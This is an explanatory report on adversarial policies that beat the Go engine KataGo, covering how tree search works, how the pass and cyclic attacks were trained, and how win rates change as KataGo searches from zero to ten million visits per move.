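# Does more search at play time protect Go engines from adversarial exploits?

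## How a Go engine searches, and what it means to exploit one

A Go engine is a program that plays the board game Go. KataGo, a free engine that David Wu released in 2019 and that volunteers now train with donated computing time, was the strongest public engine when researchers began to attack it in 2022. It chooses its moves using a neural network and a tree search. The network estimates how good a position is and which moves are promising, and the search looks ahead by applying the network to positions that could arise later. The network stays the same once training ends, but the user can set the amount of search, from none to millions of positions per move.

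Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won all 1,000 games against KataGo's best network of the time when that network played without search. When the same network searched 10 million positions per move, the program still won 72% of 50 games, so more search helped but did not solve the problem. How much search at play time can protect an engine with a weak spot in its network, and why the protection is limited, depends on how the search works and how researchers build such an opponent.

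### The rules of Go needed here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group, whatever its size, and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both. A group is alive if its owner can always prevent its capture and dead if its owner can no longer save it. Players often leave dead stones on the board because capturing them takes extra moves.

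A player may also pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its own stones and the empty points they surround. White adds a fixed compensation for moving second, 6.5 points in these experiments. Human players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Games between programs usually follow the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step and count the board as it stands. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version that removes only stones trapped inside groups that an algorithm can prove uncapturable. Under these rules, a program that passes too early can lose a game that humans would have scored as a win.

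Most groups branch out across the board like a tree, but a cyclic group closes into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. Under the ordinary capture rule, the opponent has to fill the liberties both outside and inside the ring to capture it. Large rings are very rare in normal games, but they are not hard for people to handle. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the owner of the ring can simply capture the stones inside it first, since those have few liberties and no good way to defend. In the cyclic attack, which the adversary used to win the games above, it lures KataGo into building such a ring, surrounds it, and captures it before KataGo rescues it.

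### From the network to a move

KataGo's network takes the current position as input, together with the recent moves and the rules in force. Two of its outputs matter for play. Before any search, the policy head gives every possible move a probability, called its prior. The value head estimates the chance of winning from the position. Both learn from games that KataGo plays against itself. The policy head learns to predict the moves that the search preferred, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. Other heads, such as one that predicts which player will own each point at the end, serve only to speed up learning.

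When KataGo plays without search, it takes its move straight from the policy head. Researchers count this as one visit per move. With search, it uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of future positions. The root of the tree is the current position and each branch is a move. A visit adds one position to the tree, in three steps:

1. The program starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each position it follows the move with the best selection score (explained below), until it comes to a move whose resulting position is not yet in the tree.
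2. It adds that position, and the network evaluates it once. The value head supplies an estimate of the chance of winning, and the policy head supplies priors for the moves that could follow. If the game is over at that point, the real result replaces the estimate.
3. The program walks back up to the root and includes the new estimate in the average value of every position along the way.

For a move c at a position x, Wang and colleagues give the selection score in a form equivalent to this:

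score(c) = V(c) + α · P(c) · √N(x) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the value estimates collected at and below c, P(c) is the prior of c, N(x) is the number of visits that continued past x, N(c) is the number of visits through c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits. All values are from the point of view of the player to move at the root, so at the opponent's turns the program subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest score. A move with no visits has no average yet, so KataGo gives it the average of the position above it, minus a penalty that grows as the search covers more of the moves with high priors.

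To see how the two terms interact, suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A has received 90 of them and has a prior of 0.50 and an average value of 0.60, so its score is 0.60 + 0.50 × 10 / 91, or about 0.655. Move B has a prior of only 0.02, no visits, and a starting value of 0.46. Its score is 0.46 + 0.02 × 10 / 1, or 0.66, so the next visit goes to B. If the value head then rates the position after B at 0.30, B's score drops to about 0.40 and the search returns to A. If A's average stays the same, B doesn't get a second visit until the position has had roughly 1,000. A low prior and one poor evaluation can therefore postpone a move for a long time, but the search never drops it permanently because the square root keeps growing.

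After the last visit, the program picks a move at the root at random, with weights that depend on the visit counts. Under match settings, it almost always picks one of the most-visited moves. Visit counts are a steadier guide than average values, because a move can have a high average after two lucky evaluations, but it gets thousands of visits only if its average stays high. By default in matches, KataGo also compares moves by a cautious lower estimate of their value, as Tseng and colleagues describe, so it can choose a well-tested move over one with more visits.

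Visits per move are a fair measure of the computation used, since a visit normally requires one network evaluation. The measure is not exact, because Wu told Wang and colleagues that KataGo stores evaluations and reuses them when the search returns to a position, which typically reduces the computation by 20% to 50%.

### What visits buy in ordinary play

More visits reliably make an engine stronger against ordinary opponents. Strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which converts win rates into points, with a 400-point lead corresponding to about ten wins for every loss. Wang and colleagues played KataGo networks of different strengths against each other at many visit counts and found that each network's rating rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of visits. For one early network, they estimated that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points, or nearly 150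 points per doubling.

The researchers used a chain of comparisons to place their 2022 victim on the scale of human professionals. They started with ELF OpenGo, an engine that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players while searching 80,000 positions per move. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least nine times out of ten, which gave it a rating of at least 4,245 on goratings.org, a site that rates professional players. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, and the early KataGo network just mentioned was about as strong as that version. The 2022 network without search won only 27 of 3,200 games against this early network at 1,600 visits, which puts it some 823 points behind. Adding the 150 points to 4,245, then subtracting the 823 points and another 834 for the difference between 80,000 and 1,600 visits, gives a rating of about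 2,738, the level of a weak professional. As a check, they looked at the online server KGS, where a slightly earlier KataGo network without search was about level with the top 100 European players.

On the same scale, the 2022 network passes the best humans at around 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues use 64 visits as the threshold for the stronger networks that KataGo released in late 2023 and 2024. They also trained their own network, using a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional design. It was much weaker per visit and needed about 65,000 visits to reach a similar rating.

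| Network | Visits per move | Estimated rating | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 2,738 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 8 | 3,063 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 512 | 4,500 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 64 | 3,951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 64 | 3,967 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 32,768 | 3,863 | Tseng and colleagues |
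| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 3,974 | Tseng and colleagues |

For comparison, the top human rating was 3,845 when Wang and colleagues made their estimates, and the highest in the site's history was 3,877 when Tseng and colleagues made theirs.

These numbers are rough, and they all assume that ratings are transitive, meaning that if one player is far ahead of a second, and the second far ahead of a third, the gaps add up. The later estimates also start from the figure of 2,738, so they inherit any error in it. The first comparison is weak too because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, 20 wins out of 20 only establish, at 95% confidence, a win rate above about 83%. When they rated AlphaZero, DeepMind's engine, at 800 visits, they got 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813 depending on which weaker program, at which setting, they used as the reference. A threshold of 64 or 128 visits could therefore easily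 be off by a factor of two or more. Most of the experiments that matter use victims with 4,096 visits or far more, and at that level the margin over human players is too large for such errors to erase.

### How researchers make an adversary

In these experiments, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and the victim is an engine with a fixed network and a stated number of visits. Wang and colleagues give the attacker what they call gray-box access, meaning that it can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but cannot see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so the restriction is deliberate. Tseng and colleagues note that an attacker who could copy the weights would immediately win half of the games by playing the victim against itself, without learning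 anything about its weaknesses. The researchers also track how much computation an attack uses, because an attacker could win by training a better engine for longer than KataGo or letting it search deeper, and those wins would reveal little about any flaw in KataGo.

KataGo learns by playing against itself and training on the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues adapted this into what they named victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of the victim and trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn, because the aim is to beat the victim, not imitate it. The adversary's network starts from random weights and has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the 2022 victim.

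A random network loses almost every game against a strong engine, which makes learning difficult at the start. The extra prediction heads help because even a lost game shows who owned each point at the end. Training also follows a curriculum, in which the adversary first plays an early, weak network from KataGo's training history and moves on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passes a threshold (50% at first, 75% later). Once the adversary can beat the final network when that network plays without search, the curriculum raises the number of visits instead.

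The adversary also searches, normally with 600 visits per move. Ordinary MCTS uses one network for both sides, so it models the opponent as playing the way the program itself would. This suits self-play but is a poor assumption when the opponent is a different program. Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) therefore uses the victim's own network at positions where the victim is to move, and keeps the usual selection rule where the adversary is to move. This lets the adversary explore the replies this victim is likely to make, including its mistakes.

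A-MCTS has two main variants. In A-MCTS-S (for "sample"), the program draws the victim's reply at random from the victim's policy head. This accurately models a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does, since looking ahead sometimes changes the victim's choice. In A-MCTS-R (for "recursive"), the program runs a separate tree search for the victim at every position where the victim is to move. If the simulated victim has the same settings as the real one, this is as good a model as the attacker can have, apart from the randomness in the search itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that simulating 100 victim visits adds about 60,000 visits to each move of a 600-visit adversary. By the same arithmetic, fully simulating a victim with a million visits would add 600 million. Almost all the results therefore come from A-MCTS-S or a close relative, A-MCTS-S++, which also averages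 the victim's policy over rotated and mirrored boards, as KataGo does.

Because of this choice, when a victim gets more visits and the adversary wins less often, part of the drop may come from the adversary's model of the victim becoming less accurate, rather than from the victim playing better. Wang and colleagues raise this as a possible confounder.

The adversary uses 600 visits, while its victims often have thousands or millions, so it probably does not win by looking further ahead. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, Wang and colleagues found that the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits and gained nothing from more.

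### Losing to amateurs, beating KataGo

The adversary is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic-attack adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The test was not quite fair to the adversary, because its search still predicted replies as if its opponent were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have changed much, since the adversary also does badly against KataGo networks other than the ones it trained on.

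The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call this kind of relation non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign that the adversary exploits a weakness specific to KataGo, because a program that had simply become better at Go than KataGo would also beat amateurs.

It was not obvious beforehand that such a circle would exist at this level. Earlier work, which Wang and colleagues discuss, had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. Idealised versions of self-play also provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training only approximates those versions, and Go is far too large for perfect play, so some weaknesses were certain to remain. Nobody could know without trying how easily an attacker could find one, or whether it would still work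 once the engine searched.

The circle also limits what we can learn from the ratings above. An engine at 4,500 points should almost never lose to a 17-kyu player, and the rating is a good guide as long as the opponent plays something like normal Go, but it does not describe the engine's worst case. An adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on how often the victim loses in that worst case, because a stronger attack may exist that no one has trained yet. A high win rate against a victim with many visits is therefore solid evidence of a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the adversary had too little training or the wrong kind.

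## The first exploits, and how far small amounts of search stopped them

Wang and colleagues found the pass-adversary before they found the cyclic attack. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network when KataGo played without search, but it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits per move. This is the best evidence for the view that a blind spot in the network matters little because an engine that searches ahead will find the mistake before making it. Several people defended this view in 2022, and they were right about this exploit.

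### Tempting KataGo to pass

The pass-adversary takes a corner of the board, leaves the rest to KataGo, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. Human players would call those stones dead, and KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes too early. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points in its much larger area because enemy stones are still there, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

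Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network misjudged the final score by only about 2 points, while KataGo's was off by more than 220, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions. The researchers suspect that KataGo's network failed because such positions look very different from those in its self-play games.

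To check that passing caused the losses, "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" stopped KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside the territory it was certain to keep. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,600 games. Training the pass-adversary had taken about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The same training method found the cyclic attack once passing was blocked.

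### Eight visits, sixteen visits, thirty-two

The researchers had trained the pass-adversary only against victims without search. When they gave KataGo 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 15.3%. In those games, the adversary still chose its moves as if KataGo played directly from its policy head. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search instead, it won 87.8% of games against the same 8 visits. Most of the apparent protection at 8 visits therefore came from the adversary's poor model of its opponent, the confounder that Wang and colleagues warn about.

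When KataGo used 16 visits, however, the adversary won only 8% of games even with the accurate model, and from 32 visits it could not exploit KataGo at all. Giving the adversary more visits did not raise its win rate either, in a test using the model that needed less compute against KataGo with 8 visits.

Wang and colleagues had earlier made a stronger claim. They reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman" in the abstract of one workshop version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), and above 80% in another abstract under the same title. Their 2023 figures do not support either rate, because the pass-adversary stops winning well short of the roughly 128 visits at which KataGo surpasses the best humans.

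They also tested four simple attacks that needed no training. The Edge attack plays random legal moves as close to the edge as possible, and the Spiral attack fills the same area in a fixed order. The Random attack plays anywhere, and Mirror Go copies the opponent's last move across a diagonal. Each attack passes if the victim has passed and ending the game would win. Edge did best, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. These attacks usually won only because of White's 6.5 points of compensation, and they almost never won as Black. The pass-adversary, by contrast, won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

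An earlier KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to Edge and Random when it played without search. It was much harder to beat with 4 visits, and none of the simple attacks worked well against the 2022 network with 4 visits either.

### Why so few visits are enough

The adversary refutes KataGo's pass with a single move, its own pass, which ends the game. The real result then replaces the network's estimate, and that result is the same even if the value head is completely wrong about the position before the pass.

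Suppose the value head gives KataGo a 0.99 chance of winning after it passes (the numbers here are invented). The first visit to the pass records that 0.99. A later visit tries the adversary's reply of passing too, which ends the game in a loss for KataGo, scored as 0. On the opponent's turns, the search favors moves with low values for KataGo, so further visits through the pass tend to repeat that reply. After one evaluation of 0.99 and three visits to the finished game, the average for the pass is about 0.25, while other moves may still be near 0.99. The search then spends its remaining visits on the other moves.

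This also suggests why 8 visits do not always suffice. The search must try the adversary's pass at least once, and it may try other replies first if the policy head gives that pass a low prior. KataGo also chooses its move mainly by visit counts, so if its own pass has a very high prior, that pass can collect most of the visits in a small search before its average value drops far enough. An adversary that simulates the search can steer towards positions where this happens. A search with 32 visits has more chances to correct the error. That protection would probably hold even against an adversary trained on searching victims, since training cannot change the result of a finished game.

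### The argument that search is the remedy

When the pass attack became public in 2022, several Go players objected on an online forum that KataGo had won by any human standard and lost only on a scoring technicality. One of the researchers answered that KataGo had trained under the same rules, which ignore an enemy stone only if it could never live, even if its owner made unlimited moves in a row. The stones in these games did not meet that condition. One objector checked the definition and withdrew his criticism. Another participant pointed out that KataGo stops passing when it searches more under the same rules, so a difference in rules could not be the whole explanation.

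A more lasting objection was that the network's mistake didn't matter because search was an adequate fix. Search is there to check the network's suggestions, and hardly anyone runs KataGo with as few visits as the attack required. One participant argued that training the weakness away would use up part of the network's capacity, or make KataGo slower to pass against human opponents, for no gain in realistic games. A participant also reported that David Wu, KataGo's creator, had reproduced the bad passes with the network alone but not with even a tiny amount of search. Wang and colleagues later listed the passing attack among the results that Wu had independently confirmed.

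The researcher who replied conceded that with a small search budget KataGo didn't look far enough ahead to avoid the losing pass, and that a larger budget solved the problem. He still considered the attack a real exploit of the policy network, and he added that the team had promising early results with attacks that won in other ways.

The hopeful view also has a theoretical argument behind it. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, note that an engine with unlimited search could enumerate every outcome and would always find the best move. Wang and colleagues say the same. The selection score from the previous section shows why, at least in outline:

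1. Every legal move has a prior above zero, so the search never drops one permanently and eventually visits every move at every position. Every game ends, so the tree eventually reaches finished games with exact results.
2. Take a position where the best move is ahead of a rival by a gap Δ in average value. The search returns to the rival only when the rival's second term makes up the gap. After N visits to the position, the rival has therefore had roughly α · P · √N / Δ visits, where P is its prior. As a share of all visits this is α · P / (Δ · √N), which shrinks towards zero.
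3. The average value of the position thus approaches the value of its best move, and the network's first estimate becomes one term among an unlimited number. The same reasoning then applies to the position one move earlier, and so on back to the root.

The conclusion holds however bad the network is, but the argument does not establish how many visits are needed to correct a given mistake. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and the largest search that Wang and colleagues tested used 10^7 visits per move. They consider search on the scale the argument requires to be computationally impossible. A few dozen visits stopped the pass exploit only because the exact result was two moves away.

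### Two extra stones

Lan and colleagues tested blind spots unrelated to passing. They added one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from real games and looked for cases where KataGo then went badly wrong. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. A strong KataGo using 800 visits made these estimates. The stones also had to lie inside settled territory.

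They counted two kinds of failure. In a policy attack, KataGo chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 0.5. In a value attack, its estimate of that chance was wrong by at least 0.5. A failure counted only if KataGo handled the original position correctly, and one failure was enough for a game to count. The tests with search used 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind engine, had played against itself.

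| Visits per move | Losing move, one added stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Wrong estimate, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

Search helped again, but it took more visits than in the pass games. A handful of visits did not protect KataGo's moves. With one added stone, the attack succeeded slightly more often at 5 and 10 visits than at 1, although the difference was only two or three games out of 19. Search also increased the computation needed to find a wrong estimate, from about 1,000 KataGo queries per game when KataGo had 1 visit to about 76,000 when it had 50.

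In one of the researchers' examples, Black can kill a group of white stones and win a large area. After the researchers add two stones, KataGo with 50 visits instead saves four black stones elsewhere. The policy head gave the killing move such a low prior that the search had not yet found how valuable it was. Unlike the losing pass, this mistake does not come one move before the end of the game, so the search has to rely on the network's estimates to correct it.

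Search also made KataGo's mistakes harder for amateurs to recognise. Three amateur players examined a sample of the attacks. After seeing KataGo's original choice, they recognised every losing move as wrong when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had searched. Lan and colleagues explain that search helps the engine avoid the most obvious errors.

Wang and colleagues object that Lan and colleagues' setting is unrealistic. KataGo's network also sees the recent moves, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo played a poor move a turn earlier. An attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves could also win more easily, for example by making it resign. Lan and colleagues concede that they can find positions that an engine misplays but cannot steer the engine into them.

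One of their own experiments supports the first part of the objection. They averaged KataGo's policy over two orderings of the recent moves so that the network relied less on the last one. Without any search, this cut the policy attack's success rate to 58% with one stone and 89% with up to two, both lower than the rates with 25 visits of search alone. Some of these failures therefore came from how the network uses the move history.

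Lan and colleagues argue that 50 visits is a serious test because MuZero, a later DeepMind engine, was superhuman with that many. However, Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo network is not superhuman at 50 visits.

### A copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits

The evidence least favourable to the hopeful view came from *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers and colleagues, 2022). They adapted a method from poker research in which a program uses a shallow search and a simple hand-made evaluation to play against a fixed strategy. Its winnings give a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win. They replaced the poker-specific parts with deep reinforcement learning and a search that uses the opponent's own policy. Like Wang and colleagues, they trained against victims with increasing amounts of search, but attacked a single version of the network.

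The first exploits beat a proprietary copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when it played without search and in 65% when it had 800 visits per move. Search helps much more than this against ordinary opponents. The 2022 KataGo network, for example, gains about 1,760 rating points from 512 visits. If AlphaZero gained as much, an ordinary opponent that won 90% of its games against the version without search would win fewer than one in 2,000 against the version with search.

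It is less clear whether a superhuman engine lost those games. Nobody had tested this copy against KataGo or a human player, and Wang and colleagues could not play against it because it is not public, so they estimated its strength through other programs. The three estimates in the previous section all fall below the top human rating. A fourth, through the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, puts the engine slightly above Lee, but it treats a match with two hours of thinking time per player as if it had been played at one second per move. Wang and colleagues conclude that the engine was somewhere between a top-300 player and slightly superhuman.

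## The cyclic attack against KataGo, from no search to ten million visits

The copy of AlphaZero that lost most of its games at 800 visits may not have been superhuman, so those losses don't rule out that enough search would protect an engine. The cyclic attack is a harder test of whether search helps. Wang and colleagues used it against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate is 32 times as many as the 2022 network needs to surpass the best humans. They then used it at one million and ten million visits.

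### What training found once passing was blocked

The researchers trained a second adversary, the cyclic-adversary, against KataGo with their rule against early passing switched on, and it learned to win mostly by capturing cyclic groups. The rule makes KataGo slightly weaker. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the same network without it when neither side searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The rule also makes KataGo vulnerable in a seki, a position where whichever side moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The rule usually forbids passing there, so KataGo plays on and loses the stones. Another adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, won by setting up such positions, but it lost to KataGo without the rule. The researchers therefore tested the cyclic-adversary against KataGo both with and without the rule,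 and it beat both.

### A typical win, move by move

FAR AI's *Game analysis*, on the project's website, walks through a game that the adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Several of the researchers work at FAR AI, a research organisation. The commentary is by Kellin Pelrine, a team member who plays at 6 dan, an expert amateur level.

The adversary, playing White, makes poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. Pelrine agrees that a strong human in KataGo's position would have a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary begins to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which are dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo, which may make KataGo more likely to ignore later moves there.

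From move 74, the adversary used the four stones to start an encirclement, and over more than 100 moves it surrounded a cyclic group of KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the group and won by a huge margin, with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find. The game lasted another 109 moves after that, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In a game at 4,096 visits that FAR AI also describes, the estimate swung repeatedly. It was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, and above 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and was back below 1% at move 272, just before the capture.

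The adversary gives away most of the board to set up the trap, so it either wins or loses by a lot. FAR AI's page *Cyclic attack* shows sample games against KataGo at ten million visits, of which the adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5. The trap also needs room, and against KataGo at 8,192 visits the adversary built its rings only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger and won only on those boards.

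### The win rate from no search to ten million visits

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests. The 95% intervals, calculated for this report from the number of games, give the range of true win rates consistent with each result.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
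| 4,096, without the rule | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million, without the rule | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million, without the rule | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

At 4,096 visits, the adversary did slightly better without the rule, so it wasn't exploiting the rule. The drop from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance. The drop from 82% to 72% is less certain, because the intervals overlap and the difference is only five games out of 50. The true win rate could be almost the same at one million and ten million visits, or it could fall by considerably more than ten points.

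The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 72% when it used ten million, which cut the adversary's lead from about 620 rating points to about 160. The extra search therefore gained KataGo about 460 points. In ordinary play, the same increase would be worth roughly 1,700 points at the rate Wang and colleagues measured for an early network, nearly 150 points per doubling of visits. An ordinary opponent that won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits would then win well under 1% at ten million. This comparison is rough because it extends the measured rate to much larger searches, but only a very large error could account for the difference.

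### Training against more and more search

The adversary could still win at these settings because it had trained against a victim that searched. Its curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used KataGo networks of increasing strength, all without search, and ended with the 2022 network. The other 17 kept that network and raised its visits from 2 to 131,072, usually doubling them at each stage.

Wang and colleagues' Go expert examined randomly chosen games at regular intervals during the adversary's training. At around 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating the 2022 network, which played without search, using a different attack. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties and surrounded that group with stones that KataGo could have captured at once. KataGo often lost the group by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected.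 This attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

By 270 million steps the adversary was mostly using the cyclic attack, but it struggled against a victim with search until nearly 500 million steps. The researchers think the early versions left too few moves between KataGo's last chance to save the group and the capture. Successful attacks at 4,096 visits seem to need a gap of at least three moves, and the adversary began to produce such positions regularly only near the end of training. Search stopped the simpler traps, but with more training the adversary found ones that were harder to detect.

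That extra training took a lot of compute. KataGo's visits kept increasing while the adversary stayed at 600 visits per move, and the compute needed to generate a training game grows in proportion to KataGo's visits. A game in the last stage uses 128 times as much KataGo search as a game at 1,024 visits. In total, training the cyclic-adversary took 2,223 days on a V100 graphics processor, about 109 times as much as the pass-adversary. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used no more than about 14% as much compute. But it played only about 1 million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million.

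Against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits, earlier versions of the adversary won 64.6% of games after 750 GPU-days of training and 94% after 1,206. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days, almost half of the total, added less than two percentage points at that setting. By then, the adversary was training mainly for larger searches.

A version of the adversary that had trained only against up to 256 visits did much worse against search than the final one. With the passing rule on, it won between 72% and 79.6% of games against KataGo at 2,048 visits, depending on how much the adversary searched. Without the rule, it won 77.6% of 500 games. The final adversary had about the same win rate when KataGo used one million to ten million visits, roughly 500 to 5,000 times as many. It had trained for only 9% more steps, 545 million instead of 498 million. In these games, both versions played the same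 KataGo network.

An adversary's win rate therefore depends partly on how far KataGo's visits in the test exceed those the adversary trained against. The older version faced eight times as many visits as it had in training. The final version faced about eight times as many when it won 82% at one million visits, and 76 times as many at ten million. Some of the decline in the table probably comes from the limits of the adversary's training, so the table doesn't show how many visits KataGo would need against an adversary trained at ten million.

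### Why more search by the adversary helps less

The older adversary seemed to gain a little from searching more. Its results at 2,048 visits ranged from 72% to 79.6% across tests with different amounts of its own search, but each test had only about 64 games, so the difference could be chance. The final adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits.

One likely reason is that the adversary's model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's search, so some of the adversary's extra visits go into replies that a searching KataGo might not play. The older adversary did much better when it simulated KataGo's full search. With 200 visits of its own, it won all 90 games at each setting up to 128 KataGo visits. Higher settings took too much compute to test.

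The adversary's losses also suggest a problem with its model of KataGo. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In every game the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In six of them KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another of its groups. KataGo's search may have found the danger, but these are also ordinary moves for finishing a game that is already won. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played badly and let KataGo escape. In some of these games the adversary's search had predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, so the adversary delayed the capture. When it simulated KataGo's search, it found the right move.

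Wang and colleagues then tested the same idea on the games at one million visits. The adversary had lost nine of the 50, and the expert found that in five of those nine it had held a winning position before making a mistake. They took the last winning position from each of those five games and had the adversary choose its move again, keeping its usual 600 visits but varying the amount of simulated KataGo search.

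With no simulated search, the adversary repeated its mistake in all five. Ten simulated visits corrected two of them, and 100 corrected a third. Of the last two, one took 10,000 visits and the other 100,000. Once the adversary found the correct move, it kept finding it at every higher setting.

If the adversary had gone on to win all five games, its win rate at one million visits would have been 92% instead of 82%. With 100 simulated visits, it would have been 88%. Both figures assume no later mistakes by the adversary. The extra computation for simulating 100 visits is only about 6% of the visits KataGo was using. The researchers also played full games with a weaker version of the adversary against KataGo at 8,192 visits. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with more simulated search, though not steadily, and each setting had only 48 games.

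### What could bias the results

KataGo searched with 10 processor threads in the games at one million visits and 1,024 in the games at ten million, while the other tests used one thread. More threads let a search finish sooner, but each thread chooses its next position before it has the results from the others, so the same number of visits tends to produce weaker play. The researchers accepted the weaker play because the games would otherwise have taken too long.

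This would make the adversary's win rate too high, but probably not by much. Even 1,024 threads account for only about one in 10,000 of the visits in a ten-million-visit search at any moment. An earlier version of the study reported the same 72% over 25 games with 40 threads, though a sample that small could miss a real difference.

Wang and colleagues also point out two problems with using the decline in win rate to measure how well KataGo deals with the attack. First, a victim with more search plays differently from the ones the adversary trained against, which may make the adversary less effective even if the victim judges cyclic groups no better. Second, KataGo may build fewer rings when it searches more, for reasons unrelated to recognising the danger. They compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, however bad they are at identifying them.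 To avoid both problems, the researchers also took single positions from lost games and gave KataGo more visits to find the right move.

The adversary also didn't change its play between games, had never trained against more than 131,072 visits, and modelled KataGo as playing without search. A stronger attack might win more often at every setting in the table. The 72% win rate is therefore a good reason to think KataGo is still vulnerable at ten million visits, but a poor estimate of how vulnerable it is.

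### What ten million visits cost

Wang and colleagues report that searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. This is 125 times as much search as ELF OpenGo used against top professionals.

Newer networks and graphics cards have cut the time. In the online Go forum post *KataGo speeds of different hardwares*, a user reports about 6,500 visits per second on an RTX 4070 graphics card with a newer, 18-block KataGo network. At that speed, ten million visits would take about 26 minutes. The shortest sample game at this setting lasted 306 moves, so KataGo would have made 153. Those moves would take more than six days at an hour each, and almost three days at 26 minutes each.

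The defender has to spend this compute again in every game. The attacker spends most of its compute on training, which it does once, and it can reuse the trained adversary for as long as KataGo's network stays the same. During play, the adversary uses only 600 visits per move, compared with KataGo's ten million. Training against victims with more visits still takes more compute, and Wang and colleagues say that victims with search were harder to exploit in this sense and still lost less often.

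They conclude that more search is a practical tool for making KataGo more robust, but not a practical defence on its own, because the adversary still wins most games at search levels that few users could run. KataGo's developer has since trained newer networks on cyclic positions, but Tseng and colleagues still found a cyclic attack that won 56% of games against one of them at 65,536 visits.

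## Lost positions replayed with up to a billion visits

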